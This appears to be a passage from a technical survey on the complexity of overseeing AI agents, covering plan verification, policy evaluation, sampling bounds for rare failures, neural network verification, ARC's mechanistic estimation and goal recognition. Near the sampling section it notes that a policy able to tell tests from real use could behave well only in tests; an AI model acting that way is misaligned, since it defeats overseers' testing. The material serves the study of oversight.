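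Restricting the actions makes planning easier only if the restrictions are severe. Bylander shows that planning remains PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes NP-complete if actions never delete facts, because then no action has to occur twice and the shortest plan has at most $F$ steps. If actions have no preconditions, planning is in P. Bylander also guessed that planning would be easier than PSPACE if actions had a single effect and a bounded number of preconditions. Later work refuted this for two preconditions, but the case of one precondition and one effect is still open. For that case, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, used a satisfiability solver to search for the problems whose shortest plans are longest. The maximum is 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six, whereas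 unrestricted STRIPS problems of the same sizes can require 31 and 63.

### Plans too long to write down

To move a tower of $n$ disks, the arm has to move the $n-1$ smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore $T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1$, which gives $T(n) = 2^n - 1$. The plan for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves, and an ordinary computer can check them in about a second. Checking the plan for 64 disks at a billion moves per second would take more than 580 years, even though the running time is polynomial in the length of the plan.

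In some planning problems, even the shortest plan passes through every possible state. *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* (Jonsson and Backstrom) describes one with $n$ facts and $2n$ actions whose shortest plan has $2^n - 1$ steps. The facts work like the digits of a binary counter, and each action can switch one digit only when the lower digits are in the right position. A fast algorithm can tell whether a plan exists for any problem in this class, but no algorithm can write out all the plans in polynomial time, because some are too long. So an overseer can sometimes learn quickly that a goal is reachable when no planner could deliver the plan in a reasonable time. *Automatic Reductions from PH into STRIPS* (2020) shows how to translate a large family of logical questions into short STRIPS problems whose plans can also be exponentially long.

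A planner could instead provide a short description of a long plan, such as the recursive rule for the Towers of Hanoi. Bäckström and Jonsson study descriptions built from macros, which are named sequences of actions that can contain other macros. If a plan has such a short description, an overseer can look up any action in it, such as the millionth, in polynomial time without writing out the earlier ones.

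But many plans have no short description. Suppose a binary counter has an extra switch, which the agent may set either way at each of the $2^n - 1$ steps. There are then $2^{2^n-1}$ shortest plans, and Bäckström and Jonsson show that almost none of them can be compressed to a polynomial number of bits. An agent that sets the switch at random will almost certainly produce one of these incompressible plans, although in this example the overseer could ignore the switch, because it has no effect on the goal.

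Short descriptions of plans can also be hard to check. Suppose every solvable planning problem had a plan with a short description from which a program could quickly read off the actions in order, and suppose a short certificate could always confirm that the description was correct. Then every solvable planning problem would have a short certificate, and NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly anyone believes. So an overseer who receives a page of rules instead of a billion moves has less to read but may find the plan no easier to check, unless another arrangement, such as a debate between two AI systems, can expose a faulty step.

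Many practical problems have plans of moderate length. According to Bäckström and Jonsson's 2011 paper, most benchmark problems for planners are NP-complete or easier. If the overseer limits plans to a length it is willing to read, planning in STRIPS is NP-complete and the plan itself is the certificate. Checking has the clearest advantage in this case.

### Showing that no better plan exists

An overseer may want to know more than whether a plan works, such as whether the agent took an unnecessary detour or had to break into the cupboard to get the key. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) works out how hard it is to confirm that a plan is as short as possible. It also covers hierarchical planning, in which a plan must follow a set procedure as well as reach the goal. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*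 (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) settles the cases the earlier paper left open.

The table combines their results and uses two classes larger than PSPACE. EXPTIME contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. coNEXPTIME contains the questions whose "no" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time.

| What the overseer asks | STRIPS | Hierarchical, without variables | Hierarchical, with variables |
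|---|---|---|---|
| Does this plan solve the problem? | in P | NP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is this plan as short as possible? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is this length the shortest possible, if the plan itself is not given? | PSPACE-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |

If a 100-step STRIPS plan is not the shortest, there is a plan with at most 99 steps, and an overseer who is shown that plan can check it quickly. The question of whether a given plan is the shortest is therefore in coNP. To confirm that the 100-step plan is the shortest, the overseer would have to rule out every sequence of up to 99 actions, and nobody knows of a short certificate that always makes this possible.

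If the planner gives only the length of its plan, the question of whether a shorter plan exists becomes much harder relative to its size. The number 1,048,575 takes up 20 bits, but a shorter plan that disproves the claim could have a million steps. Each extra bit doubles the length the planner can claim, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the question, and the problem is as hard as planning in general. The extra hardness comes entirely from the way complexity theory measures difficulty relative to input size, since including a million-step plan makes the input longer but gives the overseer no further information about the alternatives.

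Lin and colleagues show that, in the worst case, confirming that a plan is within $k$ steps of the shortest is as hard as confirming that it is the shortest. They also cite earlier proofs that deciding whether a plan would still work with some of its actions removed is NP-complete. An overseer can easily test whether any single action is unnecessary. But some actions can be removed only together, such as picking up a box and putting it down again, and a plan with 100 actions has $2^{100}$ subsets of actions that could be removed.

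The same results apply to safety if we give each action a cost that represents its risk. Helmert and Röger include the proof that deciding whether any plan has a total cost of at most $K$ is PSPACE-complete. To confirm "this plan has a total risk of 3", the overseer only has to check the plan and add up the costs. "No plan has a total risk below 3" is a claim about all plans, including very long ones made of tiny risks. "Nothing this agent can do will ever drop a disk" is too, because it means that a planner whose goal was to drop a disk would find no plan. (When outcomes are uncertain, even the risk of a single plan can be hard to compute.)

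An overseer can often avoid having to check claims about all possible plans by setting a limit in advance. If the total risk must be below 5, the planner can prove that it has met the limit by presenting one plan. The overseer could also ask a second planner to look for a safer plan. The overseer can quickly confirm any safer plan it finds, but a failed search shows only that this planner did not find one with this much computation. Some planning programs can supply a certificate that no plan exists, but these certificates cannot always be short unless NP equals PSPACE.

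### Checking that a plan follows a procedure

In hierarchical planning, the agent starts with compound tasks, such as "pay the supplier", and a set of methods determines how it may break them down. One method might split this task into "get approval", "transfer the money" and "file the receipt". Other methods would split those further until only basic actions are left. A plan is valid if its basic actions can be carried out, reach the goal and result from a permitted breakdown. The last condition is useful to an overseer who cares how the agent reaches its goal.

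The overseer sees only the list of basic actions and has to reconstruct a breakdown that would produce it. This problem is NP-complete, with the breakdown as the certificate. Lin and colleagues show that it remains NP-complete even when there is nothing to break down. Suppose a procedure contains fifty separate signing tasks, each with its own rules about what must come before and after it, and the agent's log contains only the entry "sign" fifty times. The overseer has to work out which entry belongs to which task, and the number of possible matchings grows factorially with the number of tasks. If the procedure fixes the complete order of the tasks, checking takes polynomial time and is similar to parsing a sentence. The overseer also avoids the search if the agent records which task each action belongs to and how it broke the tasks down.

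Checking can become much harder when the problem is written with variables. Instead of writing out 3,540 separate actions for the Towers of Hanoi, people usually write one action, "move disk $x$ from $y$ to $z$", and list the objects that can replace the letters. This makes little difference for a STRIPS plan, because the overseer can quickly match each action to the general form. But a compound task with $n$ variables that can each be 0 or 1 stands for $2^n$ different tasks. Lin and colleagues use the variables to store a complete state of a STRIPS problem. Each method replaces the task with one that stores the next state, so the breakdown can run through exponentially many states before it produces the few actions that the overseer sees. Deciding whether those actions are valid is then at least as hard as deciding whether the STRIPS problem has a plan.

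That result showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard, and Lauer and colleagues show that it is EXPTIME-complete. Their proof uses a plan with no actions. Some methods let a task disappear without producing any actions, so to check this plan, the overseer has to decide whether every task in the procedure could disappear in this way. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no polynomial-time checker can work for all such procedures, whether or not P equals NP.

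The difficulty drops to PSPACE-complete if every method has to produce at least one task. In the 2023 International Planning Competition, this was true of 11 of the 24 sets of problems with fully ordered tasks and 8 of the 11 with partly ordered tasks. Fixing the order of the tasks makes checking fast when there are no variables, but it does not lower the worst-case complexity here.

### Policies that always reach the goal

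Bäckström and Jonsson show that predicting even a single action can take a great deal of work, even if the overseer knows that the problem has a solution. They turn each 3-SAT formula into a planning problem in which the agent must begin with one of two actions, "commit to satisfiable" or "commit to unsatisfiable". After the first, it can reach the goal only by setting the variables so that the formula is true. After the second, it has to go through every possible assignment and show that each one fails. Every such problem has a plan, but only the correct commitment leads to the goal. If an overseer could always predict a successful planner's first action in polynomial time, P would therefore equal NP. A guess would still be right half the time if satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas were equally common.

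If P ≠ NP, this rules out a single fast program that covers all problems, but not a separate predictor for each set of actions and goal, built with unlimited preparation time. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, prove a limit on these predictors too. They study universal plans, which are policies that give an action for every state. They prove that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, not every STRIPS problem has a universal plan that reaches the goal from every state where that is possible, chooses each action in polynomial time, and fits into a polynomial amount of memory.

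The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes between P and PSPACE. NP covers questions about whether something exists that passes a test. The next level includes questions such as whether some choice works against every reply, and each further level adds another alternation of "some" and "every". The hierarchy collapses if, from some level on, more alternations add no new problems. Most researchers think it doesn't collapse, but this too is unproved.

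The proof encodes all 3-SAT formulas with $n$ variables using one set of actions and one goal. The agent can set each variable to true or false once, and can mark a clause as satisfied when one of its variables has the right value. The goal is to have every possible clause marked. Each formula has its own starting state, in which the clauses it doesn't contain are already marked. The agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and it never needs more than $8n^3 + 2n$ steps. A small, fast policy for this goal would therefore be a small, fast solver for every formula with $n$ variables. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the hierarchy collapses if such solvers exist for every $n$, even if nobody can find them.

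An agent that follows short plans is easy to build if it can be either slow or large. A table with the best action for every state is fast but exponentially large. A short program that searches for a shortest plan before every move needs little memory but can take exponential time. An agent can also be small and choose each move quickly if it may take exponentially many moves. If every action can be undone, as in the Towers of Hanoi, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach any reachable goal. With three disks, Jonsson and colleagues' bound on the average length of such a random walk is 1,053 moves, while the best plan takes seven. An overseer can be confident that this agent will eventually succeed but can't predict its next move.

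A predictor that gives a perfect planner's next action in every state is a policy that always reaches the goal. The theorem implies that it cannot also be small and fast for all problems, however long the overseer spent preparing it. It also implies that an agent that chooses its actions quickly with limited memory must fail on some solvable problems or take exponentially long to solve them. An overseer with a copy of that agent's program can still predict its actions with the same amount of computation as the agent uses.

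## Theorems on evaluating a policy when outcomes are uncertain

A STRIPS action always has the effects in its description, so an overseer can check whether a plan works by going through it once. If a robot's gripper sometimes slips, the same plan can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and the overseer needs to know how often it fails. Planning researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and an expected immediate reward $R(s, a)$. The probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached state $s$.

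The value $V(s)$ of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. The values satisfy

$$V = R + \gamma P V,$$

where $V$ and $R$ are lists with one entry per state and $P$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. In words, the value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

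### When all the states fit in a list

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of an agent building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the castle, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It has to choose an action in only two states, "no moat" ($N$) and "moat" ($M$).

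The natural policy is to dig until there is a moat and then build. Its values satisfy

$$V_N = 0.9\left(\tfrac12 V_N + \tfrac12 V_M\right), \qquad V_M = \tfrac12 + 0.9\left(\tfrac14 V_N + \tfrac14 V_M\right).$$

The solution is $V_N = 9/13$, about 0.69, and $V_M = 11/13$, about 0.85. That completes the evaluation.

To find the best policy, the overseer can test whether changing one action would help. If the agent builds once without a moat and then goes back to the old policy, its value in state $N$ is $\tfrac14 + 0.9 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac{9}{13}$, or about 0.72. This is more than the old policy's 0.69, so the overseer changes the policy to build in both states. Solving the equations again gives $V_N = 10/13$, about 0.77, and $V_M$ of about 0.87. No single change improves this policy, so it is optimal. Under it, the agent never digs and finishes after four actions on average instead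 of five.

With $n$ states, ordinary elimination solves the evaluation equations in about $n^3$ steps. With $k$ actions there are $k^n$ policies, but a planner doesn't have to try them all, because it can find the best one by solving a linear program:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

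Evaluation has one equation per state, and planning has one inequality per state-action pair. The sand castle example has two equations and four inequalities.

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) explains that the number of arithmetic operations in Khachiyan's method grows with the number of digits in the input. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that avoids this dependence on digits, which makes it "strongly polynomial". Yinyu Ye had already proved in 2011 that such algorithms exist for Markov decision processes with a fixed discount factor. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for a two-player version of Markov decision processes, in which an opponent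 chooses the action in some states.

When there are few enough states to list, an overseer can feasibly find the best policy itself and compare the agent's policy with it. Evaluating a policy is still slightly easier than finding the best one, because many processors working in parallel can evaluate a policy very quickly. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy is P-complete, and most researchers believe that P-complete problems gain much less from parallel processors.

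Requiring short plans reduces an overseer's work but makes planning harder for the agent. Littman and colleagues prove that finding a good plan is NP-complete if the plan must have fewer steps than there are states and actions. A short plan has to use the same action in many states, and it is hard to work out which states can share an action without making the plan much worse. Evaluating the short plan is still easy.

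### When variables describe the states

A robot whose situation depends on 60 yes-or-no facts has $2^{60}$ states, about a billion billion. The equation $V = R + \gamma PV$ still holds, but it has one line for each state. Littman and colleagues show that when states are described by such facts, deciding whether a plan without loops succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete.

The hardness proof uses a plan with a single action. The action sets the $n$ variables of a logical formula at random and evaluates the formula, and the plan succeeds if the formula is true. The plan succeeds with probability above one half exactly when most of the $2^n$ assignments satisfy the formula, and deciding this is a standard PP-complete problem. Evaluation also belongs to PP because each run of a plan corresponds to a sequence of coin flips that anyone can replay quickly.

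A program could decide whether a good enough plan exists by guessing a plan and then evaluating it. NP^PP is the class of problems that a program can solve by guessing a short certificate and checking it with instant answers to PP questions. Littman and colleagues prove that planning without loops is complete for this class. In their proof, the planner sets the first $k$ variables of a formula, the rest are set at random, and the question is whether the planner can make the formula true more than half the time.

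Uncertainty raises the complexity of checking a short plan from P to PP, and of finding one from NP to NP^PP. Checking looks easier than finding with or without uncertainty, since the planner must also guess the plan, but nobody has proved that NP^PP is larger than PP. Both classes lie inside PSPACE.

The difference disappears for plans with loops. Like Bylander, Littman and colleagues simulate a Turing machine, but they use a single action that advances the machine by one step and a plan that repeats this action until the machine accepts. Evaluating the plan is PSPACE-complete even though nothing is random, and planning is no harder because there is only one plan worth considering.

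| | Evaluate a given plan | Find a good plan of limited size | Find a good policy of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in a list | in P | NP-complete | P-complete |
| States described by variables, short runs | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| States described by variables, runs of any length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Some agents submit plans that leave the order of some steps open. Littman and colleagues give a five-step plan for a sand castle, with three attempts to dig and two to build, where at least two digs must come before any building. The plan succeeds with probability 0.656 if all the digging comes first and 0.672 if the last dig comes between the two attempts to build. A cautious overseer wants to know the probability of success under the worst permitted order. This problem is coNP-complete even when the states are listed explicitly,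 because the number of orders grows quickly with the number of steps. The overseer can avoid it by requiring the agent to commit to one order.

### Agents that see only part of the state

A robot may not know whether a closed box is empty. Its best action can then depend on everything it has observed so far, and with ten possible observations per step there are $10^{20}$ possible histories after twenty steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy when the agent can't observe the full state is PSPACE-complete, even if runs are short and the states are listed one by one. Martin Mundhenk, Judy Goldsmith, Christopher Lusena and Eric Allender showed in 2000 that if variables describe the states and runs can be exponentially long, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. If runs have no length limit, no algorithm can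 decide whether a good enough policy exists.

Hiding information from the agent makes planning much harder but hardly affects the difficulty of evaluating a plan, provided that the overseer's model includes the facts the agent can't see. The overseer tracks pairs consisting of the state of the world and the current step of the plan, and each pair leads to the next with a known probability. Littman and colleagues note that their proofs don't depend on how much the agent can see, so evaluating a plan of limited size is still in P when the states are listed individually, and still PP-complete for short plans when the states are described by variables.

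Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, for example because the outcome depends on what another agent does. In *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, Haslum and Jonsson study plans that must work whatever happens, for an agent that observes nothing while acting. Deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, and their bound on its length is $2^{2^n}$ steps for $n$ facts. Checking that a short plan always works is a coNP problem, since a single bad sequence of outcomes refutes it. The overseer can't estimate a failure rate instead, because there are no probabilities to sample from.

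### Estimating success from sample runs

When the probabilities are known or a simulator is available, the overseer can run the policy many times and count the successes. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$, and the share of successes in $N$ independent runs is $\hat p$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

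A sample of 738 runs is enough to estimate $p$ to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and 18,445 runs are enough to estimate it to within one. These numbers are the same whether the policy has two states or $2^{60}$.

Sampling still fails on the hard cases of PP, where the success rate is extremely close to the threshold. But if the overseer only needs to distinguish plans that succeed at least 90% of the time from plans that succeed at most 10% of the time, a few dozen runs are enough to check any one plan. Deciding whether any plan succeeds at least 90% of the time is still NP-hard, because planning without randomness is a special case. An overseer who can accept approximate answers therefore has a clear advantage over the planner.

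The runs themselves may be expensive. Each one includes all the computation the agent does, so if the agent searches for an hour before it acts, 18,445 runs take 18,445 hours of computing. A loop that seldom ends can make even a single run too long. (Researchers have also tried to forecast a model's success from the results of smaller models.)

Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3, so after $N$ runs without a failure, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show at this confidence level that the failure rate is below one in a million, the overseer needs about three million runs without a failure, which would take 5.7 years on one machine at one minute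 per run. If one run fails, the overseer needs about 4.7 million runs in total. A policy that meets the target can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a failure.

Both bounds assume that the runs are independent and that test conditions match those of deployment. Sampling treats the policy as a black box, so it gives no information about situations the tests leave out. Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's real trips take place in snow, but none of its tests do. A robot that always falls over in snow could pass three million tests and still fail on 1% of its trips, ten thousand times the rate the tests appeared to support. A policy that can tell a test from real use could also behave well only in tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

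### Proving properties of neural policies

If the policy is a neural network, the overseer can examine the network directly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(z, 0)$. Once the overseer knows which units are "on" (with $z$ above zero), the rest of the network's computation is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off.

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network's output break a simple bound. Their proof builds a network out of a 3-SAT formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the network computes

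$$1 - \max\left(0,\ 1 - (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)\right),$$

which is 1 if any of the inputs is 1 and 0 if they are all 0. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. The total equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. Finding an input that breaks the bound is therefore as hard as satisfiability, and proving that there isn't one is coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks had 300 ReLUs each, by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

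Current verifiers start with a range for each input and calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the final range stays within the safe limit, the property holds for every input in the starting ranges. The calculated ranges are often too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, a calculation that treats the two terms of $x - x$ separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Verifiers reduce this error by tracking how the units depend on the inputs. When that isn't enough, they split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unit is on and one where it is off. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. These verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters if the question concerns small changes to one image, but large language models are far beyond them.

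These proofs cover one decision of the network, while a policy makes many in a row. An overseer can bound the chance of failure over a whole run with a certificate, here a function $F$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and satisfies

$$F(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, F(s')$$

in every other state, where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action. The average of $F$ then can't rise during a run, so the chance of ever reaching a failure state from $s$ is at most $F(s)$. The overseer has to check only a single step from each state, however long the runs are. Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained a second neural network to supply a function of this kind along with the policy, and verified the results on small control problems such as balancing a pendulum. The method needs a precise model of the world and a precise definition of failure. "The two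 aircraft are less than 150 metres apart" is precise enough, but "the user has been misled" is not.

### Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, is working on estimates that are weaker than proofs but need less computation than sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a model $M$, a distribution of inputs, and a detector $C$ that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic. The aim is to estimate how often $C$ outputs 1. Suppose it does so only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate it. An overseer who knows the structure can instead estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

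ARC conjectures that knowledge of a network's structure always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. An estimator $G$ receives the network's parameters $\theta$, an explanation of their structure that is about as long as $\theta$ or shorter, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It may use as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network would take, and its average squared error must be no larger than the error from those runs. It must also be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it deduces the answer from the structure instead of extrapolating from examples. The explanation could satisfy this definition by simply stating the answer, so ARC adds a random context $c$ to the network's input $x$ and requires

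$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

A short explanation can't list the answers for all the contexts.

An overseer also needs a way to find the explanation. ARC hopes to build it up during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. The estimator would then use the explanation without checking it. In the version of the principle where the estimator has to check the explanation, ARC would multiply the time allowed by the number of parameters. The scheme is therefore better suited to a developer who can watch the whole of training than to an overseer who gets both the network and its explanation from someone else.

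*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple networks with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the units layer by layer. The approximation records the mean of each unit, the covariance of each pair and, for more accuracy, similar quantities for larger groups, called higher cumulants. This works because each unit in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and the higher cumulants are small.

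Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers of width $n$ and a small enough error $\varepsilon$, the method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial units, but they tested the method on ReLUs. At width 256, their best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The existing code spends most of its running time on minor steps that the theory leaves out.

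The results on rare events are the most directly relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold, with a budget equal to 5,695 sample runs. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Their method still had an error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. At that probability, the rule of three would require well over a million runs.

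A trained network is much less regular than a random one. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method, possibly because the guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) shows how little is known about even tiny trained networks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC failed to fully understand one with 432. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited the public to improve on the methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers of width 256, a size at which the methods' lead over sampling had started to break down.

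ARC has also applied the principle to problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that are competitive with sampling for estimating the permanent of a random matrix and the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Both quantities are very hard to compute exactly in the worst case. The methods cover only random instances, so a planner that could choose the formula could choose one on which they fail.

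*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) examines a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always strictly beats sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as $1/N$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ grows without limit. The conjecture says that a mechanistic estimator can always keep the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. The paper gives estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random satisfiability formulas. But an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between the two organisations, found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling, is still open.

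## Plan recognition in theory and on benchmarks

An overseer who checks a plan or evaluates a policy has to know what the plan or policy is supposed to achieve. A guard watching a stranger walk through an airport doesn't know where the stranger is going, and has to infer the goal from the stranger's actions. This kind of inference is called plan recognition, or often goal recognition when researchers want only the goal and not the remaining steps.

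*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) traces the formal version of the problem to Henry Kautz and James Allen, who in 1986 looked for the smallest set of high-level tasks that would account for everything an agent had done. Their method couldn't rank explanations by likelihood, so later researchers added probabilities. Most recognisers compared the agent's actions with a library of known plans, which somebody had to write. In a city or at sea, there are far too many routes between two points to list.

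### Comparing the costs of plans

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner. The overseer supplies a STRIPS description of the world, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and the actions observed so far, possibly with gaps. The method assumes that the agent always follows a lowest-cost plan. Let $c(G)$ be the lowest cost of any plan for goal $G$, and $c(G,O)$ the lowest cost of any plan for $G$ that contains the observed actions $O$ in order. The goal stays on the list if $c(G,O) = c(G)$, which means that at least one lowest-cost plan for $G$ contains the observed actions in order.

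An ordinary planner can find $c(G,O)$ after a small change to the problem. For each observed action, the overseer adds a new fact that only this action can make true, and only after the previous observed action. The overseer also adds these facts to the goal, so any plan that reaches it must include the observed actions in order. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. Each word takes 14 actions. When the plan must include the observed actions, only TRAY still takes 14, so TRAY must be the word.

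For example, a robot on a seven-by-seven grid starts at (0,0) and moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, towards either A at (6,0) or B at (6,6). The shortest routes take 6 moves to A and 12 to B. If the robot first moves three squares up, reaching A would also require six moves right and three down, for a total of 12, which is 6 more than necessary. The robot is still on a shortest route to B, so the method rules out A. If it instead starts by moving three squares right, it is on a shortest route to both goals, and the method keeps both.

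A single wasted step can rule out every goal, including the real one. Ramírez and Geffner therefore turned the costs into probabilities in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). The new method compares $c(G,O)$ with $c(G,\bar O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does not contain the observations:

$$\Delta(G) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(G)}}.$$

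The constant $\beta$ is positive, and a larger value means the agent favors low-cost plans more strongly. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, $P(G \mid O)$, which is proportional to $P(O \mid G)$ times the overseer's prior probability for that goal.

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that A and B start out equally likely. After three steps up, $\Delta$ is $12 - 6 = 6$ for A and $12 - 12 = 0$ for B, and the probability of B rises to 99.5%. After three steps right, $\Delta(B)$ is again 0. But a route to A that leaves out any of those three steps takes at least 8 steps, so $\Delta(A)$ is $6 - 8 = -2$, and the probability of A rises to 64%. The 2010 formula therefore breaks the tie that the 2009 method left. It favors A because every shortest route to A starts this way, while some shortest routes to B don't.

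A probability of 64% is still too low if a robot going to B picks one of the shortest routes at random. Only 84 of the 924 such routes start with three steps to the right, so after those steps the probability of A should be 11/12, or about 92%. The formula compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and leaves out how many plans there are. It therefore gives A 64% after the first step to the right and the same 64% after the sixth, by which point the correct probability would be 99.9%. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge the approximation and consider it reasonable when those two plans are unique or differ in cost.

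The formula can still work when an agent takes an indirect route. In another of their examples, an agent takes a roundabout path across an eleven by eleven grid with six possible destinations. The 2009 method would rule out all six. The 2010 method favours three destinations for the first three steps. After the seventh step it favours one of those three and one other, and after the eleventh it settles on the right one.

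### How much planning recognition takes

The 2010 method calls a planner twice for each candidate goal, once for $c(G,O)$ and once for $c(G,\bar O)$. With 20 candidates, the overseer solves 40 planning problems, while the agent solves one.

A cleverer method could make fewer calls, but every exact method faces the worst-case difficulty of planning. Before the overseer has seen any actions, a goal is possible under the 2009 definition if it has any plan, and deciding whether it has one is PSPACE-complete. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that finding $c(G,O)$ is no harder than PSPACE-complete problems, because it can be rewritten as an ordinary planning problem. So exact recognition is as hard as planning, up to a polynomial factor.

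Recognition can be hard even when the overseer has seen every action. In 2015 Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo studied the NP-complete problem of checking whether a list of actions follows a hierarchical procedure, and concluded that recognition is at least as hard. An overseer who asks whether a finished list of actions amounts to "pay the supplier" has to solve this checking problem, which is a special case of recognition with missing or future actions. With plain STRIPS goals, recognition after the fact is easy, because the overseer only has to check which goals on the list are true in the final state. The difficulty is recognising the goal early enough to intervene.

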